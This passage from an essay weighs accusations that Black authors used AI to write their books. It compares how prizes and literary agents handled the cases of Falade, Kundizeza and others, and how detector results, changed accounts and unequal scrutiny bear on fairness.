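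In the public cases, the outcome seems to depend heavily on the kind of institution. The Caine Prize took a month and kept its winner. The Commonwealth Foundation also reviewed Nazir's story and found the allegations against him unfounded, according to NPR. Falade's agents dropped him within hours of their last meeting, and O'Connor Mertens's agent took about a day. A prize can leave an award in place while it investigates, but an agent in the middle of a sale has buyers waiting to commit money. That time pressure would explain much of the difference, though there are too few cases to rule out race as a factor too.

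Arts Lounge NYC reported complaints on social media that people treat allegations against Black writers as conclusive before any proper process. Okungbowa objects even to the process that cleared Kundizeza. He asks why the word of the author, his peers and the judges counted for less than a machine's output, and why people accepted the result only after a forensic review. An investigation is still likely to help an innocent author more than his word alone, because a guilty author would also deny it. But Okungbowa has a point, because an investigation can harm even an author it clears. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram result. If Black authors face more investigations, they suffer more of this harm, even when every investigation is fair.

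Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, points to another double standard, in which publishers use AI for marketing copy and editing while writers have to prove they did not use it. This double standard does exist, but it applies to white writers too.

### What the agents' account answers

Falade's agents have a reasonable reply to the charge that they could not believe a Black author had written something so good. Gerald took on an unsolicited manuscript, championed it, accepted Falade's first explanation and kept selling the book after an editor raised doubts. Arts Lounge NYC reported that Gerald still called it "genius – however it came to be drafted" after the withdrawal.

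This is good evidence that the agents did not start out prejudiced against him. It doesn't refute all of Falade's claim, because people can praise the book and still make the assumption he describes, that someone or something else must have produced a Black writer's impressive work. It also doesn't show whether the editor who first objected or the people who spread the rumours were prejudiced.

The agents also say they dropped Falade because his account changed, not because of his style. Pan African Review argues that no decision should rest only on a detector score or on prose that seems too polished, but it accepts that publishers may investigate deception. A changed account is a more legitimate reason than a detector score or polished prose, but its strength depends on what changed, which the agents have not disclosed.

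Even if agents distrust every author whose account changes, the results can be unequal if they question some authors more than others. Suppose one in five authors, honest or not, would contradict themselves when questioned twice about a book that took years to write. If agents question 50 of every 100 Black authors and 10 of every 100 white authors, they will distrust ten Black authors and two white ones. Europa Content could address this concern by saying how many other clients it has questioned about AI, what prompted the questions, and whether it gave any of them a second chance to explain.
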